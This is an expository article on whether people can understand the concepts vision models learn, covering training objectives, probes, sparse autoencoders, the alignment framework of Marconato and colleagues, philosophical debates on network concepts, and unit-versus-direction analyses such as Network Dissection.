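# Whether people can understand the concepts that vision models learn

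## How a vision model comes to have categories of its own

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image, layer by layer, into lists of numbers used for some task, such as naming the animal in a photograph or finding similar pictures. Its builders choose the network's design, the training images and the error that training has to reduce, but they don't specify what the numbers in the intermediate layers should represent. Training determines that, and a number deep inside the network may end up tracking fur, wheels or something nobody has a word for. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers track, and most of their vocabulary comes from following a single image through the network.

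### One photograph, layer by layer

ViT-5-Base is a vision model that Wang, Ren and colleagues introduced in *ViT-5* (2026) as an update of the vision transformer, a design from 2020 that is still standard. When it is given a photograph of a zebra, its input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The model cuts the photograph into 196 square patches and converts each patch into a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then update these lists. Each layer has a step called attention, which mixes information between patches, and another step that processes each patch's list separately. Through attention, a patch of black and white hide gradually comes to carry information about the legs and grass around it. One extra list, the class token, belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image. After the last layer, its 768 numbers are the image's *embedding*,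 a point in a 768-dimensional space that represents the photograph. A final set of weights converts the embedding into 1,000 scores, one for each category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The model predicts the category with the highest score, and it is right 84.2% of the time.

Each number in a layer, together with the weights that compute it, is a *unit* (or neuron). Its value on a particular image is its *activation*. A simple unit still works as described in Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a non-linear function. In a model that works on patches, a unit has a separate activation for every patch, so we can ask where in a picture the unit responds.

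Single units are often the wrong place to look, though. Suppose a layer had only three of them, with these activations on four photographs:

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 1 + unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Striped shirt | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Grey horse | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Plain shirt | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A cut-off on the sum of the first two units separates the striped things from the plain ones perfectly, which no cut-off on any single unit can do. That sum is a *direction*, a weighted combination of the units in a layer, here with weights (1, 1, 0). For activations a and a direction d, its value is the dot product a·d = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃. A single unit is a direction with one weight of 1 and the others 0. Researchers call a unit or a direction a *feature* when they take it to carry one learned concept.

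The same arithmetic measures how similarly the model represents two images. The dot product of their lists, each scaled to length one, is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point the same way. The zebra has a similarity of 0.89 with the grey horse and 0.78 with the striped shirt, so it is closer to the horse overall, even though it scores the same as the shirt on the "striped" direction.

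### Labels, images alone, images with text

Training starts from random weights. An algorithm computes how a small change in each weight would change the error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Three kinds of training differ in what counts as an error.

The oldest kind of training uses images that people have each labeled with a category. The error for an image is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct category. ViT-5 is a current example of a model trained this way.

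A second kind uses images alone, without labels or captions. Meta's current model of this type is DINOv3, described in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025). The team started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, kept 1.689 billion chosen for variety, and added images from or similar to existing research datasets. They cut two large crops and eight small ones from each image. Two copies of the network process the crops. One copy, the "teacher", is a running average of the other, the "student". The error measures how far the student's output on one crop differs from the teacher's output on another crop of the same image. A further error term compares the two copies' numbers for patches hidden from the student. The largest version has 6.7 billion weights and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and the team derived smaller versions from it.

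The third kind pairs images with text. In *Clipstral* (2026) the company Mistral describes a recent model built from a pool of about 7.6 billion image–text pairs. One network embeds the image and another embeds the text, each as a list of 1,024 numbers scaled to length one. Every training step takes in roughly 150,000 pairs. For image i, with embedding vᵢ and its own text tᵢ, the error is

−log [ exp(γ vᵢ·tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γ vᵢ·tⱼ) ]

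where j runs over all the texts in that step and γ is a scale that the model also learns. The error is small when the image lies much closer to its own text than to the rest. A mirror-image term compares each text with all the images.

The method comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs in 2021. CLIP and DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3 trained on 142 million images, are old but still in use, and a lot of interpretability work studies them. *How many labels do you need?* (2026), for example, applies both to recognising marine species. Newer models also blur the boundary between training with text and training on images alone. *SigLIP 2* (2025), by Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, describes a Google DeepMind model trained to judge, yes or no, whether each combination of image and text matches. Its training also includes an error for writing captions and, in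 the last fifth, image-only errors.

### What the training error leaves open

These errors all compare the network's output with some target. None of them includes a term for stripes, and the layers in between can do anything that makes the output right. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams define hidden units as those whose desired states "are not specified by the task". For example, they trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, to take a person and a relationship ("Colin", "has aunt") and produce the right relative. Each person had a separate input unit, and nothing in the input marked nationality or age. After training, one hidden unit distinguished English people from Italian ones, another encoded the generation, and another the branch of the family. The network also correctly completed the four facts that they had left out of training.

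A network trained on photographs can also learn categories it was never given. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a network on 2.4 million images with 205 scene labels, such as "bedroom", and no object labels. Of the 256 units in a late layer, 141 detected objects, including 15 that detected buildings, nine that detected people and six that each detected a different sort of lamp. The number of units for an object correlated 0.54 with how common the object was in a separate set of scene images, and 0.84 with how often it was the most informative object for telling scenes apart. So the categories track usefulness for the task more than frequency, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to find familiar concepts in a network, as long as those concepts are useful for its task. Zhou and colleagues had doubts about this for objects, because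 people divide a face into eyes, nose and mouth, but a network could recognise faces equally well from quite different parts.

The labels can also be far cruder than what the network learns from them. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) sorted the ImageNet photographs into as few as eight broad classes, which is at most three bits of information per image. Networks trained on those classes did at least as well as networks trained on all 1,000 categories when their similarities between images were compared with responses in the higher visual cortex of people and macaques. Networks trained on classes based on raw pixel statistics did worse than an untrained network. The choice of classes therefore matters, but three bits per image are too few to specify the fine structure that the networks learn.

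In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how much the hidden activations of a very simple network can vary without changing its outputs. The network has two layers and no non-linear step, so for an input x its hidden activations are W₁x and its output is W₂W₁x. If W₁ is replaced by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the Qs cancel and every output stays the same, but the hidden activations become QW₁x. This freedom is nearly total. They chose weights for which the hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant, and the network still placed items in a hierarchy without error. Requiring the network to perform well on new data or to be robust to noise in its input doesn't remove this freedom. But if the network has to be robust to noise in its *weights*, or if the weights are kept as small as possible,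 the similarities between hidden activations have to follow the structure of the task and the data.

Real vision models have non-linear steps, which rule out many of these substitutions, but Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of non-linear networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives a more visual example, comparing networks that draw a picture by computing the colour at each position. A conventionally trained network reproduced a butterfly perfectly, but nothing in its internal activations reflected the butterfly's symmetry.

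Large models show the effect too. When training hides some patches, the error is measured only at those patches, so the student's numbers for the visible ones can drift. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the error to all patches in a model trained on both text and images. To measure how well the patches matched the names of what they showed, it had the model outline objects from 150 named categories. The overlap with the correct outlines rose from 3.5% to 17.6%.

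### What an interpreter has to go on

Since nobody specified the categories, people have to infer them from the model's behaviour. The most common evidence is a feature's top images. Researchers run a large set of pictures (the *probing set*) through the model, sort them by how strongly they activate the feature, and look at the first few dozen. Zhou and colleagues showed paid annotators the 60 top images for each unit and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that didn't fit. In each layer, around 60% of units got a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. The method is easy to apply and often persuasive, but it shows only what activates a feature most strongly, and it can find only patterns that the probing set contains.

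A *heatmap* adds information about location. To make one, Zhou and colleagues took a top image, produced about 5,000 copies with a small random patch covering a different spot in each, and recorded how much the activation changed. A large change means the covered spot mattered. Siméoni and colleagues instead pick one patch and colour all the others by their cosine similarity to it, which shows what the model groups together but not what caused any particular activation. Their maps were clean early in training, but irrelevant patches later began to light up even as accuracy on ImageNet kept rising. The team added an error term to repair the maps.

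*Feature visualization* generates new images instead of relying on existing photographs. An algorithm starts from arbitrary pixels and adjusts them to raise a feature's activation, or to bring the image's embedding closer to a chosen direction. Jensen (2026), in *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, tried this on the smallest transformer version of DINOv3, which has an embedding of 384 numbers. Plain optimisation tends to produce fine-grained noise that scores well but shows nothing recognisable, so Jensen randomly cropped and altered the image between adjustments and penalised roughness. With the embedding of an alpine photograph as the target, the results clearly showed mountains, snow and a lake, but they were too saturated, objects were duplicated or misplaced, and repeated runs gave different pictures. Much of this probably comes from the method rather than the model, and a viewer can't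 easily tell which parts.

A *linear probe* starts from a human concept instead. The researcher freezes the model, collects embeddings of images with known labels, and fits one set of weights that predicts the label from the embedding. If this works, the embedding contains a direction for the concept. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports similar results on ImageNet categories for the mid-sized versions of three models: 83.56% for DINOv3, 81.95% for SigLIP 2 and 79.33% for CLIP. On types of aircraft the same models reach 81.97%, 62.80% and 56.65%, so how easily a probe can recover a concept depends a good deal on the model. A successful probe shows that the embedding contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

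### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need a concept to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that searches for directions without one. Part of the motivation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units. The SAE takes a layer's activations a and rewrites them as a sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. An encoder E computes how much of each element to use, z = E(a), and a decoder D adds the elements d₁ to dₘ back together, usually with a constant b:

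D(z) = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a charge for using many elements:

loss = ‖a − D(E(a))‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

A larger λ makes the description sparser. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a common variant that drops the second term and sets all but the k largest entries of z to zero. Jensen's SAE found about 12,000 directions in DINOv3's 384 numbers, most with a recognisable theme.

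The three-unit layer can illustrate the purpose of sparsity. Suppose a dictionary has the elements "animal" (3, 0, 0), "garment" (1, 2, 1) and "stripes" (1, 2, 0). The zebra is then animal plus stripes, the striped shirt is garment plus stripes, and the other two photographs need one element each. The dictionary describes the four photographs with six non-zero numbers, while the units themselves need nine. But a dictionary with one element per photograph would need only four and reconstruct everything just as well, without an element for stripes. The loss rewards short descriptions, and whether these match concepts that people have must be checked case by case.

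The dictionary also depends on the images used to fit it. A model's *training distribution* is the population of images that its training set samples, including how often each kind of image occurs. An SAE has a training distribution too. Karmacharya and colleagues fitted their SAE to activations on ImageNet photographs, then had GPT-5.5 name each element from its 25 top images in the same collection. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the names will still fit after a distribution shift, when the images come from a different population.

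There are three questions to answer. The first is whether people can interpret a model's categories at all, and how they would know that they had done so correctly. The second is what could make "striped" mean the same thing for a network and a person, given how much the training error leaves undetermined. The third is whether an interpretation that is right for the images that produced it also holds for new ones.

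## What it means to understand a learned concept

Suppose one element of an SAE dictionary has zebras, striped shirts and pedestrian crossings as its top images, and someone labels it "stripes". Whether that person now understands the element depends on what else they can do. At least five abilities count as understanding a feature:

- *Naming*: giving the feature a word or description, such as "stripes".
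- *Locating*: pointing to the part of an image that the feature responds to.
- *Predicting*: saying, before running the model, how strongly the feature will respond to a new image.
- *Knowing its use*: saying what the rest of the network does with the feature, for instance that without it the model would label zebras as horses.
- *Having the concept*: applying the concept oneself, to new cases and without the model's help.

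People can have some of these kinds of understanding without the others. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions a classifier that had learned to label pictures "wolf" based on snow in the background. Someone who took the label at face value would have had a name for the output, but would have made bad predictions for a wolf on grass. After looking at a few hundred images, a person may also predict a feature's responses quite well and still have no word for it.

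Someone can predict when a feature is active and still be wrong about what the model uses it for. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or changing it disrupts what the concept does in the model's predictions. He discusses an image classifier in which up to 37 units matched "airplane". In follow-up work on such units, removing them lowered performance on individual classes by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben expects that even removing all 37 airplane units would do little harm, but this is a guess. If researchers remove only some of the units, the rest may compensate.

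Finally, a person can know all this about a feature and still lack the concept. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of "intraepithelial", a word that a doctor may need but most patients don't understand. A patient can learn that a feature has this name, see the region it responds to and hear that it raises the score for a disease, yet be unable to find the same thing on the next slide. More often, people have the concept but don't know which unit to look at, as nearly everyone would with "striped".

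### The red sports car

Marconato and colleagues also describe a model that tags a picture of a red sports car as "positive". A heatmap highlights the car, which shows where the model responded but not whether it responded to the car, the colour red or sportiness. All three occupy the same pixels, so a sharper heatmap wouldn't help distinguish them.

If a model's response can only be to cars in general, to red, or to sportiness, photographs of a blue sports car and a red hatchback are enough to tell which. A response to cars in general will appear for both, a response to red only for the hatchback, and a response to sportiness only for the blue car.

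The model might also require a combination, such as a car that is red. Then the most useful images are those that lack exactly one of the three properties, because the response disappears only if the missing property was necessary. A red speedboat, which is red and sporty but not a car, completes the set:

| What the response requires | Red speedboat | Blue sports car | Red hatchback |
|---|---|---|---|
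| Car | no | yes | yes |
| Red | yes | no | yes |
| Sporty | yes | yes | no |
| Red car | no | no | yes |
| Sports car | no | yes | no |
| Red and sporty | yes | no | no |
| Red sports car | no | no | no |
| None of the three | yes | yes | yes |

Every row has a different pattern, so three well-chosen photographs are enough to identify the rule if it is a simple list of requirements. But the rule could also be something like "red or sporty, but not both". Three yes-or-no properties can occur in eight combinations, which allows 2⁸ = 256 different rules, and telling them all apart takes an image of every combination. The zebra, grey horse, striped shirt and plain shirt in the three-unit layer example cover all four combinations of two properties (animal or garment, striped or plain), which is why they were enough to distinguish a direction for "striped" from one for "animal".

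Other properties may matter that nobody thought to list, such as glossy paint, a low camera angle or a racetrack in the background. Photos in ordinary collections seldom differ in only one property, and this can mislead people even when they choose the concept themselves. For example, a method called TCAV fits a linear probe for a chosen concept and tests whether moving the activations along the probe's direction changes the model's predictions. Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange objects among the probe's images, the direction for "basketball" may instead be a direction for "orange".

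### Gavagai

This is a relative of a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is trying to translate a language that no outsider has ever studied. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "gavagai". "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but Quine argued that nothing makes it the uniquely correct one:

1. The linguist's evidence for the meaning of "gavagai" consists of the situations in which speakers use the word or agree to it.
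2. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a momentary stage in a rabbit's life, and the reverse holds too. "Rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" and "rabbit stage" therefore fit exactly the same situations.
3. Follow-up questions don't help. To ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, the linguist needs a translation of "same", and can adjust it (to "part of the same animal as", say) until any of the readings fits the answers.
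4. A word's meaning consists of nothing beyond what evidence of this kind could settle.
5. So there is no fact of the matter about which of these things "gavagai" refers to.

In *Gavagai again*, Williams (2008) states the central claim that the rival translations make little difference to which sentences are true. Step 4 is the easiest to reject. Without it, the argument shows only that the linguist cannot find out what the word refers to, which would still be a problem for anyone in the linguist's position.

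*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) places engineers in that position when they try to work out what a black-box model's categories refer to. Räz (2023) makes a similar comparison for single units in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, suggesting that where people see a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

But the plane is a milder case than the rabbit. A shiny tube with bars isn't always a plane, so a photograph of polished pipework would separate the two, whereas no photograph can separate a rabbit from its undetached parts. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) notes that Quine never explicitly says a word has infinitely many possible meanings, and that he worries more about meanings that always apply together. Quine writes, "Point to a rabbit and you have pointed to a stage of a rabbit". This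 kind of ambiguity is harmless for someone who wants to predict a feature's responses, because readings that agree on every possible image give the same predictions. Predictions can go wrong when readings agree on every image anyone has checked but disagree on later ones.

One common reply to Quine is that people do learn words, because they find the same things similar. Quine thought that people have an innate sense of similarity. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* shows that a learner who ranks possible meanings by plausibility can learn words even if every word has infinitely many candidate meanings. The learner only has to rule out the meanings ranked above the right one, and can ignore the rest. The paper also gives a limit on how weak the ranking can be. Rane and colleagues add that shared experience helps people understand each other. One person may think of a red, sweet apple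 and another of a green, tart one, but their bodies, culture and language give them enough in common to talk about apples.

This reply works for people because the speaker and the learner rank possible concepts in roughly the same way. An interpreter can't assume that a network shares this ranking, because whether training leads it to favour "plane" over "shiny tube with bars" is what the interpreter wants to find out. The theory of natural latents is meant to fill this gap by giving conditions under which different learners of the same data must arrive at matching concepts.

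Another reply is to use causal tests. Quine's linguist can only observe behaviour, whereas an interpreter can change a network's activations and see what follows. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses tests of this kind to give an account of what it means for a network to carry out a computation. The interpreter writes down a small causal model, for example one in which "striped" and "horse-shaped" together produce the answer "zebra", and specifies which activations correspond to each variable. Changing a variable in the small model should then have the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. If the interpreter runs the network on a grey horse but sets the "striped" activations to their values for a zebra, the answer should change to "zebra". If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong, even if those activations track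 stripes well.

Causal tests are good at exposing features that carry information the network doesn't use. They can't distinguish "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part", since variables for the two would have the same value on every image. The results also depend on which correspondences between variables and activations the interpreter allows. A contrived enough correspondence could make almost any explanation fit, and Geiger and colleagues treat the question of which ones to allow as closely related to what it means for a network to represent something.

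### The name transfer game

Neither reply includes much about the person who is supposed to understand the concept. Marconato and colleagues define interpretability as a machine's ability to communicate with a particular person, and they set out mathematically what that requires.

They start with a set of factors in the world, G₁ to Gₙ, such as an object's shape, its colour and the lighting. Together these produce an image. The machine turns the image into its own variables, M₁ to Mₖ. The person turns the same image into human concepts, H₁ to Hₗ, and has names for them. The person's concepts needn't match the factors. For example, a colour-blind observer misses some differences in the scene, and most people can see that an apple is red without knowing anything about the biology that ripened it.

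Some models make their predictions from variables that are meant to be interpretable, so those are the variables to use when communicating with a person. For an ordinary model, an interpreter has to extract variables from its activations, as an SAE does. The extraction can fail in two independent ways. The extracted variables may match the person's concepts but misrepresent the model, or they may represent the model accurately but in terms the person can't follow. Marconato and colleagues call the first problem a lack of *faithfulness* and the second a lack of *alignment*.

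To explain alignment, they describe a game. A person has a set of knobs, one for each concept, and a display of the machine's variables. Turning the "colour" knob changes only the colour of the object in the image. If the variable M₃ changes when the person turns this knob, but not when they turn any other, the person can call M₃ "colour". The game succeeds if every name means the same thing for the machine's variable as it does for the person's concept.

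The oldest condition for this is *disentanglement*, a word that researchers apply both to concepts and to representations. Concepts are disentangled if forcing a change in one doesn't change the others. They can still be correlated: most fire engines are red, but repainting one doesn't alter its shape. A representation is disentangled if each machine variable carries information about at most one factor. In other words, for every Mⱼ there is some factor Gᵢ such that, while Gᵢ is fixed, forcing changes in the other factors makes no difference to Mⱼ. The size of a violation is the distance between two probability distributions,

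d( p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = g)), p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = g, other factors = g′)) )

where "do" means that someone sets the factor to that value, as opposed to merely observing it. Taking the worst case over g′ and averaging over g gives a score, which is zero when Gᵢ completely shields Mⱼ from the other factors.

Alignment requires more. In the simplest case, where the concepts are disentangled and the person understands the relevant factors directly, each machine variable used for communication must have the form

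Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ)

Here π(j) picks out the one concept that belongs to Mⱼ, μⱼ is some function, and Nⱼ is independent noise. Two conditions apply:

- **D1.** While its own concept is fixed, Mⱼ doesn't change, whatever happens to the other factors. Every concept also has at least one machine variable.
- **D2.** As the concept increases, the average value of Mⱼ always rises or always falls.

The same definition applies when the person's own concepts H replace the factors. Several machine variables may correspond to one concept, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature.

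Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement, so alignment is disentanglement plus D2. Suppose the "redness" knob has five settings, and as the person turns it up, a machine variable takes the values 7, 1, 9, 2 and 4. No other knob affects the variable, so it is perfectly disentangled, and each setting has its own value, so no information is lost. But anyone watching the display would see the number jump around and would struggle to recognise it as redness. They also couldn't predict its value for a shade between two settings. With the values 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9, or the same numbers in reverse, they could do both. Disentanglement even permits the values 5, 1, 5, 1 and 5, which make some shades indistinguishable.

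D2 matters most for concepts that come in degrees. If a concept can only be present or absent, any variable whose average differs between the two cases satisfies D2 automatically. For some other concepts, D2 is too strict. A machine might represent an object's position by an angle and a distance, while a person thinks in terms of left-right and up-down. People can learn to convert between the two. Marconato and colleagues therefore also define alignment for *blocks* of variables. A block may mix its own concepts, as long as the mixing is reversible and the person can anticipate how it works. They warn against blocks that combine, say, the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky. Applying this part of the definition requires user studies, because which kinds of mixing people can follow is a psychological question.

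Concepts that influence each other raise a subtler problem. Heating a piece of metal, for example, changes its colour. Suppose M₁ is aligned with temperature and M₂ with colour, but M₁ has no influence on M₂ inside the machine. Pictures of hotter metal will change both variables, as the person expects, but if the person sets M₁ directly, M₂ won't change. Someone relying on the names "temperature" and "colour" would correctly predict how the variables respond to images but misunderstand how the machine works. A causal test like those Geiger and colleagues describe would reveal the mismatch.

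Alignment can greatly reduce the number of labelled examples needed to match variables to concepts. With ℓ yes-or-no concepts, an unaligned representation may require up to 2^ℓ examples, while the number for an aligned one grows only in proportion to ℓ. For 20 concepts, an unaligned representation may require about a million examples and an aligned one a few dozen. Alignment also rules out concept leakage, in which a variable named after one concept carries information about another.

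It doesn't guarantee that communication will succeed, because a person may be distracted or overwhelmed by information. It also doesn't have to be perfect. Someone who wants to know why a model classifies apples as ripe needs the model's colour variable to behave sensibly for red and green, but probably not for blue.

The harder problem is carrying out the game at all, because we can't change how sporty a photograph looks and leave everything else in it unchanged. In practice, people look for matches in labelled images instead, which carries the risks shown in the basketball example. The measures that existed when Marconato and colleagues wrote also assumed that the human concepts can vary independently, which is not true of temperature and colour, and probably not of "sporty" and "car" either.

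### Doctor and patient

Because H belongs to a particular person, the same machine variable can be aligned for one person and not for another. For example, a variable that rises steadily with the extent of an intraepithelial abnormality, and is unaffected by anything else, is aligned for a doctor who has that concept. It is not aligned for a patient who lacks the concept and whose nearest one may be something like "dark patch", which covers many things that leave the variable unchanged. Whether the variable is interpretable therefore depends on who is interpreting it.

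The source of names and labels therefore matters. Researchers usually get them from existing datasets, paid annotators or, as with the SAE elements that GPT-5.5 named, a language model. Marconato and colleagues warn that labels from general sources may omit a concept that an expert needs, or combine several people's meanings under one word. They suggest training a model on general labels first, then adjusting it with a few labels from the person who will use it.

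Their definition treats that person's vocabulary as fixed, but people can learn new concepts. If a patient learns to recognise intraepithelial abnormalities, the variable becomes interpretable to them without any change to the network. A lack of alignment can therefore come from what the person hasn't learned as much as from the network, and teaching the person may sometimes be easier than changing the network.

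### Do networks have concepts at all?

Talk of matching assumes that the network contains something to match. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a concept or only a correlate of one.

Some of the disagreement is over what the word "concept" means. *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) applies it to the transformations inside a transformer, because of their role in turning one representation into another, whether or not people can interpret them. In that sense every transformer has concepts. The more interesting question is whether a network's internal states function enough like the concepts people have.

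Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), argues that vision models learn concepts. Empiricist philosophers held that people form general ideas by abstracting from experience, but critics complained that nobody had explained how abstraction works. Buckner finds an explanation in convolutional networks, the design that dominated computer vision before transformers. Layer by layer, these networks convert an image into a form that varies less with position, pose and other irrelevant details, until different examples of a category have similar representations. He calls this "transformational abstraction". It would explain why networks succeed on new images, which memorisation could not explain. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and describes training as "conceptual engineering", the philosophers' term for deliberately improving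 concepts to serve a purpose. Its examples are the representations of fur and car windows in a network that classified animals and cars.

Räz makes the strongest argument on this side, distinguishing a concept's extension (all the things it applies to) from its meaning. Labels supply only part of an extension, by marking which of a set of pictures show a hangar, for example. Grasping the meaning of "cat" also requires knowing how it relates to other concepts, for instance that cats are animals and usually have fur and four legs. Networks seem to learn such relations. One scene classifier developed units for airplanes, though nobody had labelled airplanes for it, and used them to recognise both airfields and hangars. Räz concludes that networks can learn something about meaning, on an undemanding view of concepts as abilities that don't require consciousness.

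Räz is much less confident that people can tell which concepts a model has learned, since every method relies on a limited set of examples or on someone's interpretation of an image. He proposes combining methods with different weaknesses. For example, feature visualisation depends on an optimisation process that may go wrong, while TCAV doesn't. If both methods identify the concept "airplane", we should be more confident in the result, although both still need a person to recognise or choose the concept and could share that person's mistake. He also suggests testing the methods on artificial datasets with labels for parts and textures as well as whole objects.

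Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. A network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes could use their overall shape, cues that people also use (such as shoelaces), textures that reliably indicate sweaters but that people ignore, or accidents of the dataset such as the background. Networks can't be relying only on accidents, because parts of them work well when people reuse them for other tasks. But noise too faint for people to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, so the classifier must also use something that people don't. Freiesleben speculates that far more of the concepts useful for prediction are non-human.

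In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) denies that current networks have concepts. He thinks they have "functional concept proxies", internal structures that play the same causal roles as a concept in one set of tasks but not in some task outside that set. A colleague who votes on your behalf at a meeting is a proxy in this sense, because they fill your role there but not in the rest of your job.

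Boge's standard for real concepts is fairly modest, and he allows that some animals meet it. A parrot called Alex could say whether two objects had the same colour or shape, even if it had never encountered the objects. To explain this, it helps to credit Alex with several contrasting concepts that it could combine in new ways. Concepts can also grow. A student who has just heard of epigenetics has a nearly empty concept of it and may go on connecting it to other concepts for years. Boge doubts that a network trained to minimise one fixed error can do anything comparable.

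He also draws on a 2018 experiment with a network that generates pictures. The experimenters found units that matched trees, and the more of these units they set to zero, the fewer trees appeared in the pictures. The units therefore played a causal role that the concept "tree" might play. But they also found units that produced visual defects, such as greyish-violet smudges, and switching those units off improved the pictures. Boge argues that a network that treats smudges as part of a bedroom, just like beds, has learned correlations between pixel patterns and has no concept of a bed.

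The smudges are weak evidence for this. Young children believe that a tall glass holds more juice than a wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. Rane and colleagues take this to show that children lack the adult concept of volume, but nobody infers that children have no concepts. One absurd connection among many sensible ones is similarly weak evidence that a network has none. Boge's point about growth is better, though he accepts that it may not apply forever. He expected that systems with several kinds of input would make it more reasonable to speak of concepts, and models trained on both images and text are now common. They still minimise a fixed error, so his objection isn't obsolete, but they connect visual categories to a much larger network of words.

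Boge's definition of a proxy also separates proxies from concepts less clearly than it appears to, because people's concepts fail in some tasks too. The important differences are where the failures begin and how strange they are. If the generator's tree units represent something like the concept "tree", the name should also fit them for bonsai, bare winter branches and children's drawings. If they are proxies, the name may stop fitting in cases that no amount of testing on ordinary landscapes would reveal.

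## Which part of the network carries a concept

A feature can be a single unit, a direction, or an element of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Units and dictionary elements are also directions, so the disagreement is about which of the infinitely many directions in a layer should count as features, and whether finding them requires a second network.

Individual units may be special in real vision models. In the linear network that Braun and colleagues analysed, any invertible matrix could scramble the hidden activations without changing the output, so nothing set a unit apart from a mixture of units. Real vision models apply a non-linear step to many of their units one at a time, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. Because that step treats a unit differently from a mixture, training could result in each unit having its own role. Whether this happens is an empirical question,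 and researchers have changed their minds about it more than once.

### Units against random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random directions in the same layer. The images for a random direction seemed to share a theme just as readily as those for a single unit. The researchers concluded that the layer's space as a whole carries meaning, and that individual units are no more meaningful than other directions in it.

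This is less surprising than it sounds, because a trained network puts similar images near each other. The images that score highest along any direction tend to come from the same region, so they usually have something in common. The comparison also relied on people noticing a theme in small groups of pictures, which people are very good at.

*Network Dissection*, which David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues published in 2017, replaced the looking with a count. Its probing set consisted of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions, and kept the regions above that level. The overlap score for a unit and a concept is the area that lies in both the unit's regions and the concept's regions, divided by the area that lies in at least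 one of them, with areas added up over all the images. Here is the calculation for the concept "wheel" on three pictures divided into squares:

| Picture | Marked "wheel" | Unit active | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 6 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Wall clock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Distant bus | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The score is 4/10 = 0.4. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04, which is a lenient threshold. If the unit and the wheel each covered 50 squares and shared only four, the score would be 4/96, or just over 0.04. The unit would then count as a wheel detector even though 92% of its active area was outside the wheel.

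Bau and colleagues responded to Szegedy by rotating a late layer of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. A rotation replaces every unit with a mixture of units but preserves all distances and dot products between the layer's representations of images. The next layer can undo it, so the rotated layer supports exactly the same classifications. If meaning belonged only to the space as a whole, the rotated layer should have had about as many concept detectors as the original. Instead, the number of different concepts with a detector fell as the rotation grew, and a full random rotation removed most of them.

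Units do better than random mixtures, at least for concepts that people have labeled in the images. Some carefully chosen directions might still do better than units.

Rotating a layer's activations can make its units harder to interpret. Suppose one unit responds only to cat faces and another only to car fronts, each with an activation of 1. After a 45-degree rotation, one of the new units computes (cat + car)/√2, so its activation is 0.71 for either. The images that activate it most are a mixture of cats and cars, although the layer still separates the two perfectly.

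### The cat-and-car unit

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has a unit much like this without any rotation. The unit responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that launched the project of reverse-engineering InceptionV1 connection by connection, made it the standard example of a polysemantic unit. Anthropic (2023) was still using it to argue that units are the wrong components to study. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) say that single units are often interpretable, but that many represent several unrelated features.

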